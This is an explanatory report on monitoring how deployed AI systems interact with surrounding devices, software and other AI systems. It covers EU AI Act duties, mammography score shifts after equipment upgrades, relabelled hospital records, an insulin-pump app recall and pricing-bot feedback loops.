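# Monitoring how a deployed AI system interacts with other devices, software and AI systems

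## What interaction effects are and what providers must monitor

Monitoring the interactions of a deployed AI system means checking how the devices, software and other AI systems around it affect what it does. Few AI systems work alone. A program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays receives images from an X-ray machine through a hospital network and an image archive, then sends its result to a screen where a doctor reads it, sometimes next to the output of a second AI program. Several companies make these components and update them on their own schedules, so the program's behaviour can change even when nobody has changed the program itself.

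The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some of this monitoring for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The scope of this duty is not entirely clear, because the binding text covers interaction with other AI systems, but only the preamble mentions devices and ordinary software.

### Provider, deployer and technical environment

The Act's terms are useful outside Europe too. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a *provider* as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the X-ray example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, though a hospital that builds a program for its own wards is both. The manufacturer of the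 X-ray machine is neither in relation to the program, although its decisions may affect the program as much as anyone's.

*Post-market monitoring* also has a legal meaning. It covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems, in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

The Act has no single term for an AI system's surroundings. Here, *technical environment* means the devices, software, networks and other AI systems that an AI system exchanges data with, runs on or shares a task with. A *component* is anything in that environment that someone can change separately, such as the software inside a scanner. A *configuration* is the set of components, with their versions, present at one site at one time. Two hospitals can run the same AI program in different configurations, and a hospital has a new configuration after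 every update.

An *interaction effect* is a change in behaviour or outcome that depends on the AI system and another component together, and that tests of either one alone would not show. Some invented figures make this concrete. Suppose the maker of the X-ray machine issues new image-processing software that sharpens edges. Doctors who read the images unaided find 85 of every 100 pneumonias with the old software and 85 with the new. The AI program finds 88 with the old software and 79 with the new. The machine passes its manufacturer's tests, since doctors do as well as before. The program passes its provider's tests, since the provider runs them on stored images that came from the old software. The loss appears only where the two meet, and its size is a difference between two differences:

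(79 − 88) − (85 − 85) = −9 pneumonias per 100.

If the doctors had also found nine fewer, the calculation would give zero. That would mean the new software simply produced worse images, which a test of the machine alone could have detected.

### Two other reasons why performance changes

*Drift* means any change over time in a system's inputs or performance, whatever the cause. Interaction effects are one cause, and a provider that sees its figures change has at least two others to consider.

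The patients may have changed. If the hospital takes on the residents of several nursing homes, the program receives images of older lungs with more scarring and raises more false alarms, even though the machine, archive and program haven't changed.

The fault may instead lie in the program itself. If a programming error makes it treat every patient's age as zero from 1 January onwards, the error will occur at every site, whichever machine supplies the image, and the provider can reproduce it on its own computers. By contrast, trouble caused by the sharpening software starts at the sites that installed the update, on the day they installed it, and the provider cannot reproduce it without images from the updated machine. An upgrade to mammography equipment has had this kind of effect on breast-screening software.

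The sharpening case can partly be seen as a fault in the program, since a robust program would cope with sharper edges. A provider can train on varied images to make its program less sensitive to the machine that took them. But it cannot train on the output of software that nobody has written yet, and its own tests will keep missing a weakness that appears only when the program is used with another firm's product.

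### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

Suppose hospitals own five models of X-ray machine, each with four software versions in use, and three makes of archive, each with three versions. Two other AI programs are on sale for the same images, and a hospital may run either, both or neither. An AI system deployed in these hospitals could then be running in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 720 configurations. A new software version for one of the machines adds another 36, which no test before the AI system's release could have included.

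Most of the 720 will behave alike, so a provider can reasonably test a selection. But to choose that selection, the provider has to judge which differences matter. The sharpening update would probably have looked harmless to anyone choosing, since doctors did not notice it.

People who run AI systems report much the same difficulty. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected these views for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). The team first drew up provisional categories from 23 papers that either described monitoring in real use or offered methods for it. It then held three workshops in April and May 2025, the last with members of NIST's AI Consortium. More than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts took part. The team expanded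 the reading list to 87 papers by following citations and attendees' suggestions, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme.

Rao and colleagues conclude that evaluations before release take place mostly in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the dynamics of real use. They add that an AI system's output typically varies even when its input does not. This variation makes monitoring harder as well as more necessary, because a single odd answer is weak evidence that anything around the system has changed. Workshop attendees also described the strain of keeping up with rapid vendor releases and making sure they could monitor each new feature before it went into use.

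This is evidence about what practitioners find difficult. The study did not measure how often a changed component alters an AI system's behaviour. It also focuses mainly on generative AI, which produces text or images and is quite different from a pneumonia detector.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 72 of the Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's technical requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. The data may come from deployers or other sources. "Where relevant", the monitoring must include "an analysis of the interaction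 with other AI systems". The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police and other law-enforcement deployers.

The article has no test for when such an analysis is relevant. In practice, the provider will decide first, and an authority may later disagree.

The preamble contains a wider version of the same sentence. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, monitoring should cover interaction with other AI systems "including other devices and software". A recital is a numbered paragraph in which the legislature gives its reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent site about the Act, explains that a recital is not binding by itself, though courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles.

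Those extra words could considerably widen what a provider must monitor. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate its output. Software that sharpens edges by a fixed formula does not infer, so it is not an AI system. A provider that kept strictly to Article 72 could therefore study how its program interacts with the hospital's second AI program and never look at the X-ray machine. An authority that objected could cite the recital as a guide to what the legislature meant. The provider could answer that a recital may help to interpret an article but cannot add a duty to it, and that "AI systems" is a defined term. The recital's grammar adds to the uncertainty because it treats devices and software as if they were kinds of AI system.

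Binding text alone also supports monitoring the program's interaction with the X-ray machine. Article 72 obliges the provider to check continuing compliance with the technical requirements. One of these, in paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that a high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within itself or in its environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". The phrase "other systems" is not limited to AI systems. Article 15 also requires consistent accuracy throughout the system's lifecycle, and the provider must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. If the pneumonia program's accuracy falls from 88 cases in 100 to 79, its provider has a compliance problem whatever the cause.

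This seems the stronger argument for monitoring devices, but an update that works exactly as its maker intended is hardly an error or a fault, and whether it counts as an "inconsistency" is open to dispute. The argument based on accuracy avoids that problem, but it only calls for measuring performance, which a provider could do faithfully without ever recording which software version each machine was running. The provider would then learn that the program had got worse at some hospitals but have little idea why.

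Article 15(4) also covers *feedback loops*, a form of interaction in which a system's output affects its own later input. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into future operations, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. A system that no longer learns can also be part of a feedback loop if its output changes what other systems or people later send it, but Article 15(4) imposes no specific duty for that case.

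The Act's documentation rules come closer to a list of components. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical file for a high-risk system to describe, where applicable, how the system interacts with external hardware and software, including other AI systems. The file must also give the versions of relevant software or firmware (the software built into a device), any update requirements, and the monitoring plan. A provider that fills in these entries properly has a first inventory of the technical environment. If it lists the X-ray machine as an interacting device, it will find it harder to argue later that the machine was irrelevant to monitoring.

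The annex requires the file to describe relevant changes that the provider makes to the system over its lifecycle, but has no matching entry for changes that other companies make to the components around it. Article 3's definition of a "substantial modification" likewise covers only changes to the AI system, so the machine manufacturer's update does not qualify, however much it alters the results. The provider has to learn of such changes through its monitoring, and the logs that the Act separately requires provide some of the data for this.

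### When the duties apply

The timetable moved in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act. The Act's rules on classifying high-risk systems, the technical requirements for them and the obligations of their providers and deployers now apply from one of two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, among them recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services;
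- 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are, or are safety components of, products under the laws in Annex I, medical devices among them.

Article 72 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so on paper it has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because the amendment postponed both the classification of systems as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring must check. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with this reading. Its list of rules enforceable from August 2026 includes those on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy, but not those on monitoring.

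The amendment also changed the help providers will get with their monitoring plans. The original Act empowered the Commission to set a harmonised template in a binding implementing act. The amended Article 72(3) instead calls for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, and recital 41 of the amendment describes the template as voluntary. The stated benefit is that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. However, a provider of an Annex III system may see the guidance only three months before its duties begin, which leaves little time to negotiate access to data with hospitals or employers.

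No draft of this template seems to have come out by the summer of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a privacy think tank's survey written after the amendment was published on 24 July, covers each of the Commission's guidelines and drafts but gives only the 2027 deadline for the monitoring plan. The consultation notice in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) includes a draft template, but it is for reports of serious incidents under Article 73, which has its own deadlines.

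Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment program first sold in mid-2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without any duty under Article 72, even as its customers replaced every piece of software that feeds it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption is understandable as relief for existing products, but it depends on the system's design staying the same, which does not prevent interaction effects.

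### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) already requires makers of medical software to monitor their products once they are on the market, which it calls post-market surveillance. Article 72(4) of the AI Act lets these makers add the Act's monitoring elements to their existing system and plan, provided the result gives an equivalent level of protection. This option applies to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, and the July 2026 amendment left medical devices there. The amendment moved machinery to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent rules for factory robots and similar machines, including rules on monitoring, to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

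Medical software is high-risk under the AI Act only if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by an outside body. *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), by OpenRegulatory, a company that sells compliance templates, summarizes official guidance on how the Act and the medical device rules fit together. Software in classes IIa, IIb and III is high-risk, but software in the lowest risk class generally is not.

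The summary's main advice is that manufacturers can keep one quality system and one technical file, but must extend them wherever the AI Act adds something. For surveillance after release, the additions include continuous AI performance, feedback from deployers, logs and "interactions with other AI systems". The narrower wording of Article 72 has evidently carried over. OpenRegulatory also warns that a change to a product needs two separate legal tests, because a substantial modification under the AI Act and a significant change under device law are different concepts. (Its date of 2 August 2027 for the high-risk duties predates the amendment, and the current one is a year later.)

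### How far out to look

A provider that monitors devices and software still needs to limit what it covers, since an X-ray machine also depends on a power supply, a network and a staff rota. In NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement, potentially continuous, of a system in at least partial working operation. To keep the scope tractable, they limit it to the AI system "and immediate interacting components", which excludes measures of society, the wider economy or the spread of AI models.

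As a working limit, this definition suits the problem better than the text of Article 72 because it covers components of any kind. However, the document doesn't define "immediate". In the earlier hospital example, the program receives its images from the archive, so the archive is the immediate component. The X-ray machine, which sharpened the images, is one step further back. A provider that applied the definition literally would check only that the archive was delivering files correctly, and would miss the sharpening.

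The NIST team's scheme also has no separate category for interactions. Its six categories are functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A loss of accuracy after an update elsewhere would presumably fall under functionality, and the update itself under operations, which covers the infrastructure a system runs on. Different teams may well be responsible for those two categories. Operational monitoring was also among the topics that made up a smaller share of both the workshop remarks and the literature.

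## How connected devices and software change an AI system's output

Components outside an AI system can affect its results in four ways. A device may start sending different input data. Data may go missing, arrive late or have a new label. Other software may use up the power, memory or network capacity that the system needs. A correct output may never reach the person who should act on it.

Researchers have measured the first route best, mostly in breast screening, where services keep their images for years and eventually learn which women had cancer. Evidence on the second route comes from research models tested on old hospital records. The clearest cases of the last two involve diabetes devices, though it is doubtful how far those devices count as AI.

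### Changed input data

A breast-screening program typically gives each mammogram (a set of breast X-rays) a score, and a higher score means cancer is more likely. If the score reaches the *decision threshold*, the program recommends calling the woman back for further tests. Its *recall rate* is the share of women it recommends calling back. Someone must set the threshold, usually using past mammograms, and it stays fixed until someone changes it.

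Suppose ten women have scores of 0.06, 0.10, 0.14, 0.18, 0.21, 0.23, 0.26, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.52, and only the last has cancer. The program recalls women who score 0.30 or more, so it recalls two of them. The X-ray machine then receives an update that sharpens its images, and every score rises by 0.08. The women are still in the same order, with the woman who has cancer scoring highest, but the program now recalls five women, and the three additional women are all healthy.

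The general case works in the same way. Let *t* be the threshold, and let the update turn each old score *s* into a new score *g*(*s*), where *g* may stretch or squeeze the scale but never changes the order. The program now recommends recall when

*g*(*s*) ≥ *t*, which is the same as *s* ≥ *g*⁻¹(*t*).

The update therefore has the same effect as moving the threshold from *t* to *g*⁻¹(*t*), in this example from 0.30 to 0.22, although nobody has changed the setting. If scores fall, the effective threshold goes up and the program misses cancers. A small shift can matter a great deal in screening, because fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer and many healthy women may have scores just below the threshold.

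Researchers usually measure ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the update in the example does not change it. A provider that tracked only AUC would conclude that its program was working as well as before.

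Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested how changing the make of X-ray machine affects a model's output. They trained a standard image-recognition model on 12,285 breast-screening cases and set its threshold so that sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) equalled specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) on images from one make of machine. When they ran the model on images from three other makes, AUC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially.

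On one of the three machines, an IMS Giotto in Hungary, Youden's index was only 0.295. (The index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and it is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.) It rose to 0.651 when the team mapped the new scores back onto the old scale without changing their order. Because the ranking stayed the same, the misplaced threshold alone explains the loss of more than half of the attainable index. On the other two machines the index barely changed, because the model gained about as much in either sensitivity or specificity as it lost in the other.

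Changing the make of machine also meant changing the hospital and sometimes the country, so these comparisons do not isolate the device's effect. To isolate it, Roschewitz and colleagues ran another experiment with images from a single machine. Partway through a simulated run of 250 cases a week, they began to sharpen the images artificially, as a manufacturer's software update might. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed suddenly and substantially. A real update may alter images more or less than this sharpening did. Several of the researchers also worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which sells a breast-screening program and so has an interest in the correction method the paper proposes.

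### A software upgrade in a Scottish screening service

The best-documented real case involves Kheiron's own program, Mia. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested Mia version 2.0.1 on mammograms that the screening service in Grampian had taken between April 2016 and March 2019. After exclusions of 3.9%, they had 55,916 screens, all from five X-ray units of the same make and model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. The researchers knew of no differences between the units when they started. Mia's results did not affect the women's care. Kheiron ran the program and supplied the thresholds, but it could not see which women had cancer in the main dataset, and academic data scientists did the evaluation.

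The first problem, which was unrelated to the upgrade, was that Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, when the service had actually recalled 5.0%. Its AUC was nonetheless 0.95. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several makes of machine, including an older Hologic model called the Lorad Selenia, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. The researchers therefore gave the company 16,204 of the screens, with outcomes for many of them, and it calculated a threshold of 0.2938 for this site.

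With the new threshold in place, each unit's recall rate jumped at a certain point. A control chart, which plots a rate over time with limits for normal variation, is meant to catch this kind of jump. The researchers found the explanation in the image headers, the data that a machine stores with every image to record how it made it. Four of the five units had moved from version 1.7 of Hologic's software to version 1.8, and the jumps coincided with the upgrades. Because the upgrades happened at different times, this pattern is useful evidence that they caused the jumps.

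Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on version 1.7 and between 23.8% and 38.6% after the upgrade to version 1.8, although Mia itself did not change. The lowest monthly rate after the upgrade was nearly double the highest before it.

For comparison, two people in this service read every mammogram, and the first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. The first reader's sensitivity rose from 85.4% to 87.9% and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%. The upgrade had not made the images harder for people to read, so the jump in the AI system's output is an interaction effect. De Vries and colleagues report that version 1.8 contained several enhancements that might affect how images look, but they do not establish which one was responsible.

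The service screened about 1,550 women a month. If Mia had been in use and its recall rate had risen from 10% to 30% once every unit had the new software, it would have flagged roughly 310 more women each month. Somebody would have had to look at their images again, and what happened to the women would have depended on how the service resolved disagreements between the program and the human reader.

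To remove the jump, Kheiron set one threshold for each software version: 0.2712 for 1.7 and 0.4319 for 1.8. The later screens included so few cancers that the researchers had to give the company another 35 cancer cases to make the second threshold more stable. On the 45,444 screens left for testing, the software with these thresholds had an overall recall rate of 13.0% and a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 5.4% and 86.1% for the first human reader. The recall rate was now steady, but it was still more than twice the first reader's and above the UK's acceptable limit of 9%, which applies to a service with two readers and arbitration.

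This was a retrospective study of one product at one centre, with a predominantly white population, so it cannot show how often upgrades do this. The score-shift explanation also assumes that Mia's ranking stayed as accurate after the version 1.8 upgrade, but it may have worsened slightly. The AUC of 0.95 cannot rule this out because it pools both software versions, and only 66 of the 450 screen-detected cancers came after the upgrade.

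### The same pattern with other programs and machines

Another company's program has since behaved similarly on the same model of machine. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five UK screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. The system's recall rate was 6.3% on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The two machine models were used on different women, only 4,692 of them on the newer one, so this is weaker evidence than a before-and-after comparison on the same units. But two separately developed programs have now recalled more women than expected on the Selenia Dimensions, so the Scottish result is less likely to have been peculiar to Mia.

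Kelly and colleagues then connected the system to two London services, covering 12 screening sites, between November 2023 and February 2024. It read 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The team had chosen the initial thresholds from historical data and planned to keep the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. After about two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. The team raised both thresholds, and in the following weeks the system's rates were 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the first readers at each service. The adjustment met the target at the first service but missed it by more than three points at the second.

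The system's AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the retrospective and the prospective phase. The score-shift mechanism predicts this combination of an unchanged AUC and a much higher recall rate, but the combination doesn't show that equipment caused the shift. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to the gap between their 2016 tuning data and the 2023 screens, during which the Selenia Dimensions had come into use, human readers had become more specific and the mix of cases had changed. Elsewhere they write of changes in machine type doubling the recall rate, but their comparison of the two Hologic models gives a ratio of about 1.7. They give no figure for the prospective phase that separates the effect of the machines from that of the other changes over those seven years.

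Scores can also shift downwards, which is more dangerous because missed cancers come to light slowly. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a third product, iCAD's ProFound AI version 3.1, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used Siemens, GE and Philips machines. ProFound scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the median score was 10 on the Siemens machine, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women.

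Blum and colleagues first applied a single threshold of 23 to all three machines. The program flagged 23.5% of the Siemens mammograms and 5.0% of the Philips ones. Of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, the program missed 12, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE. Lowering the threshold to 16 for Philips images reduced the number of missed cancers from 12 to 8.

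Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips machine stayed poor even with a threshold set for that machine, and that a screening programme might have to stop using AI on such a device. They suspect that the AI's training included too few images of that kind. This is plausible, and it would mean that the AI had become worse at ranking the images, as well as its scores having shifted. Changing the threshold can't correct a worse ranking. But the Philips data included only 35 cancers, two of which appeared between screening rounds. With the device-specific threshold, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 59.9% to 89.6%, which includes the overall result of 85.4%. There were also too few cases to choose the thresholds on one part of the data and test them on another, so the device-specific results are probably somewhat better than the AI would achieve on new data.

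The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) found two studies that examined this directly, and both reported that scores did not mean the same thing on different manufacturers' machines. It also found that several evaluations did not state which version of the AI program was tested. The review presents the events of the Scottish case in a misleading order, as if the recall rate had fallen to 13.0% and then tripled when the machines were upgraded. The 13.0% rate came after Kheiron had set separate thresholds for the two versions.

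The problem also affects other kinds of image, such as scans of thin tissue slices. Pathologists stain the tissue before scanning it, and staining methods differ between hospitals. When Roschewitz and colleagues tested a cancer-detection model on slides from two hospitals that had supplied none of its training data, AUC again held up, but the balance between false positives and false negatives shifted.

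Professional guidance has started to distinguish between types of change. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology tools* (2026) treats a new model of slide scanner as a major change that requires full re-validation. For an upgrade within the same model, it allows a more limited check, which can include comparing colours and testing that the AI's outputs stay within set tolerances. The Scottish upgrade would have fallen into the lighter category, since the model of X-ray machine did not change. A check on the images alone might well have missed the problem, because the human readers coped well, but a check on the AI's outputs would have revealed it.

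### Missing, late or relabelled data

In the second route, the measurements are as good as before, but the AI system cannot find them. The best-known demonstration is *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), which used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital that had replaced its record-keeping software in 2008. The old system, CareVue, stored heart rate as item 211. The new one, MetaVision, stored it as item 220045, and every other measurement also received a new number. A model trained on the old records took heart rate from item 211, which was empty for patients admitted after the change, even though their heart rates had been recorded under the new number.

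The researchers trained four types of model to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care, using data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays. They had special permission to see the year of each stay, which the public version of the database hides, so they could train on earlier years and test on later ones, as in real use. They tried the models first with the 181 raw item numbers and then with 68 clinical concepts, in which experts had grouped items that measured the same thing, such as 211 and 220045. The table gives the largest fall in AUC between the first test year and any later one.

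| Type of model | Largest fall, raw item numbers | Largest fall, grouped concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network designed for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Medical practice also changed over these years, so the relabelling may not explain all of the decline. But the grouped models were used on the same patients, with the same changes in practice, and their performance fell far less. The new item numbers therefore seem to have caused most of the decline, at least for the random forest.

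A fall of 0.29 in AUC is a different kind of failure from the one in Scotland because the model's ranking of patients had deteriorated badly, so moving the threshold would not have helped. Retraining didn't solve the problem quickly either. Nestor and colleagues had retrained the models behind these figures every year on all earlier records, but at the time of the switch those records contained almost nothing under the new numbers. Of the four types of model, only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Software that grouped the items automatically from their written descriptions helped only some of the models. The manual grouping worked better but would have to be redone for any other hospital's system.

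The study also shows that ordinary testing can hide this weakness. When the researchers shuffled the years together before splitting the records into training and test sets, as most earlier work on the database had done, the random forest's AUC with raw item numbers was 0.82. When they tested the model year by year on unseen future data, its AUC averaged 0.76.

These were machine-learning models, but no hospital was using them to treat patients. The people running a live service would presumably notice if every input disappeared overnight, but partial changes are harder to spot. In the same database, staff began to record one of the blood-pressure items much more often in 2004, four years before the software changed. If a model takes account of whether a measurement exists, that change alone could alter its output.

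Late data can cause similar problems. Nestor and colleagues filled gaps in the usual way, by carrying the last known value forward. If a laboratory's connection to the records system starts to run three hours behind, a model that fills gaps this way will receive a patient's old blood result in place of the new one, and the number itself will not look wrong. The researchers also gave their models the time since each measurement. Without it, a model cannot tell whether an unchanged value means that the patient is stable or that the reading is old.

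Some failures of this type are easy to see because the AI system rejects the input. One site in the Swiss screening programme had a mammography machine that ProFound could not work with until September 2023, so Blum and colleagues had to leave out all 4,256 of its examinations. ProFound also failed to process 485 others because of technical problems or incomplete images. A provider can count these rejections, and a sudden increase is a good reason to ask what has changed at the site.

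### Competition for power, memory and network capacity

An AI system can receive perfect data and still fail because another component has used up a resource it needs, such as power. In February 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care, a US maker of insulin pumps, released version 2.7 of its iPhone app, which lets people view information from their pump and control some of its functions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported in *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* that the app could crash and the phone's operating system would automatically restart it, in a cycle that repeated intermittently. This caused excessive Bluetooth traffic between phone and pump, which could drain the pump's battery. When the battery runs out, the pump shuts down and stops delivering insulin, and the user's blood sugar can rise to a life-threatening level.

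Tandem had distributed 85,863 copies of the app in the United States. By 15 April 2024 there were reports of 224 injuries and no deaths, and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. The injury count comes from reports, so it doesn't give a reliable injury rate.

Each step in this chain was fairly harmless on its own. Apps often crash, restarting one automatically is normally convenient, and the pump was responding to its companion app as it should. The harm came from the combination, and the component that started it was an accessory the pump did not need to deliver insulin. Tandem made both the app and the pump, so the usual problem of one company not knowing about another's update applies only to the phone's operating system.

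The repair took several attempts. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024), an entry in its recall database, Tandem learned that batteries were still draining after users had installed version 2.7.1. It released version 2.8.2 in August, and in October it asked customers to delete that version and install it again. The database lists the cause as "Software Design Change". This is accurate but refers only to the app, so a search for causes that involve interaction between products could easily miss the case.

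It is uncertain how much AI was involved. The pump works with Tandem's Control-IQ technology, which adjusts insulin based on current and predicted glucose readings. The FDA does not call this AI in either document, and whether it would meet the EU AI Act's definition depends on how the software makes its predictions. The app that caused the problem was ordinary software. Nothing in the FDA's account suggests that Control-IQ's calculations were at fault. They stopped having any effect when the pump lost power, as would those of an AI-based dosing system in the same pump.

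Memory and network capacity can run short in much the same way, for instance when two image-reading programs share a hospital server and one starts using more of it after an update. The large computing systems that serve language models have their own resource faults. How much a delay matters depends on the task. In the London study, the median time from the screening appointment to the AI's finished reading was 17.7 minutes, while the first human reading took a median of 2.08 days. A network slowdown that doubled the AI's time would make no difference there and might go unnoticed. An insulin pump can tolerate far less delay.

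### Outputs that do not reach the right person

The last route affects the output after the system has produced it. On 5 February 2025 the FDA (2025) issued a safety notice about diabetes devices, including glucose monitors, insulin pumps and automated dosing systems, that send their warnings through a smartphone. Some users had not received or heard the warnings. The American Hospital Association (2025) adds, in its summary of the notice, that these users thought they had set up their phones correctly, and that some of the missed warnings may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths. Neither organisation says how many cases there were.

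The FDA lists several ways a phone can block a warning. A user may turn on "do not disturb" mode and forget about it, or the phone may put an app to sleep after a period without use. New wireless earphones or a car's audio system can change the volume of a warning or prevent it from sounding. The phone's operating system may update to a version that the medical app does not yet support. In all these situations, the glucose sensor can be accurate and the app can issue the warning on time, so a provider that records only whether the app sent the warning will count a missed warning as a success.

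The FDA advises users to check their settings at least once a month, and again after any update or new accessory. It also tells them to turn off automatic operating system updates until the device's manufacturer confirms that its app is compatible. Users who wait go without security fixes in the meantime, since the FDA lists cybersecurity updates among those that can alter warning settings. The agency is working with manufacturers so that they test phone settings continuously and tell users quickly when the recommended settings change.

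The notice is relevant to AI because an AI system that sends its results through a phone depends on the same settings. The notice itself does not mention AI, and many of these warnings do not need it, since an alarm for low glucose can simply compare each reading with a fixed level.

An example from breast screening involves AI, but it concerns a gap in existing software rather than a change after release. Kelly and colleagues found that the national database used by English screening services did not let an AI system write its results back automatically. The database also required a reason for every recall, which the AI did not supply. Eight of the nine services they interviewed still used paper to pass cases from one reader to the next, so a result that existed only on a computer could not have followed the usual path.

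People can also misread a result that was transmitted correctly. In the Swiss programme, the median ProFound score for cancers found by screening was 75 on the Siemens machine and 28 on the Philips. A radiologist used to Siemens images might reasonably find a score of 28 reassuring. Blum and colleagues warn that this difference could lead radiologists to dismiss suspicious findings, though their study was retrospective and did not test how people respond to the scores. Before the study, neither the programme nor its radiologists knew that the scores differed between machines.

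## How several AI systems produce effects that none shows alone

In the cases so far, an AI system's results changed when somebody changed a device or software. AI systems can also cause problems for one another when nobody has changed anything and each one works as its provider intended. Two systems may keep reacting to each other's outputs, or a small error may grow as it passes from one system to the next. One system may alter the records another learns from, or several may compete for something scarce, such as a doctor's attention.

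The clearest measurements come from pricing rules and cruise control, which are simpler than most AI. The hospital evidence comes mainly from simulations.

### Feedback loops between systems

In spring 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he worked out both sellers' pricing rules from the prices alone by repeatedly reloading the page. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

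Each full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

and after *n* rounds a starting price *p*₀ had become *p*₀ × 1.2684ⁿ. At that rate a price doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.2684 ≈ 2.9 rounds, or about three days. The formula fits what happened. Soon after Eisen began watching, bordeebook's copy cost $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds take that figure to about $23.7 million. The actual peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing, profnath then noticed. The next day its price was $106.23, and bordeebook's program duly followed at $134.97.

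Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin. Either program would have worked as intended in a test against a competitor with a steady price. The problem came from the product of the two firms' price multipliers, and each firm knew only its own multiplier.

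In such a loop, prices keep rising if the product of the two programs' multipliers is above 1 and keep falling if it is below 1. Two programs that each undercut the other by 1% would multiply the price by 0.9801 a round and halve it in about 35 rounds. A fixed maximum price would stop the rise and a fixed minimum would stop the fall, but Eisen points out that neither program had such a check. Either seller could have added one without knowing anything about the other's rule, and could have seen from its own records that its price was rising by 27% a day, though not why.

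The sellers had time to notice because their programs changed prices only once a day. At that pace, the price takes about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to rise from $134.97 to the peak. Programs that reacted to each other every minute would reach it in under an hour.

These were fixed rules and probably not AI in the legal sense. A program that has learned its pricing from data would have no constant multiplier for an observer to read off, but the loop would still amplify a small change whenever that change is larger after one pass around the loop.

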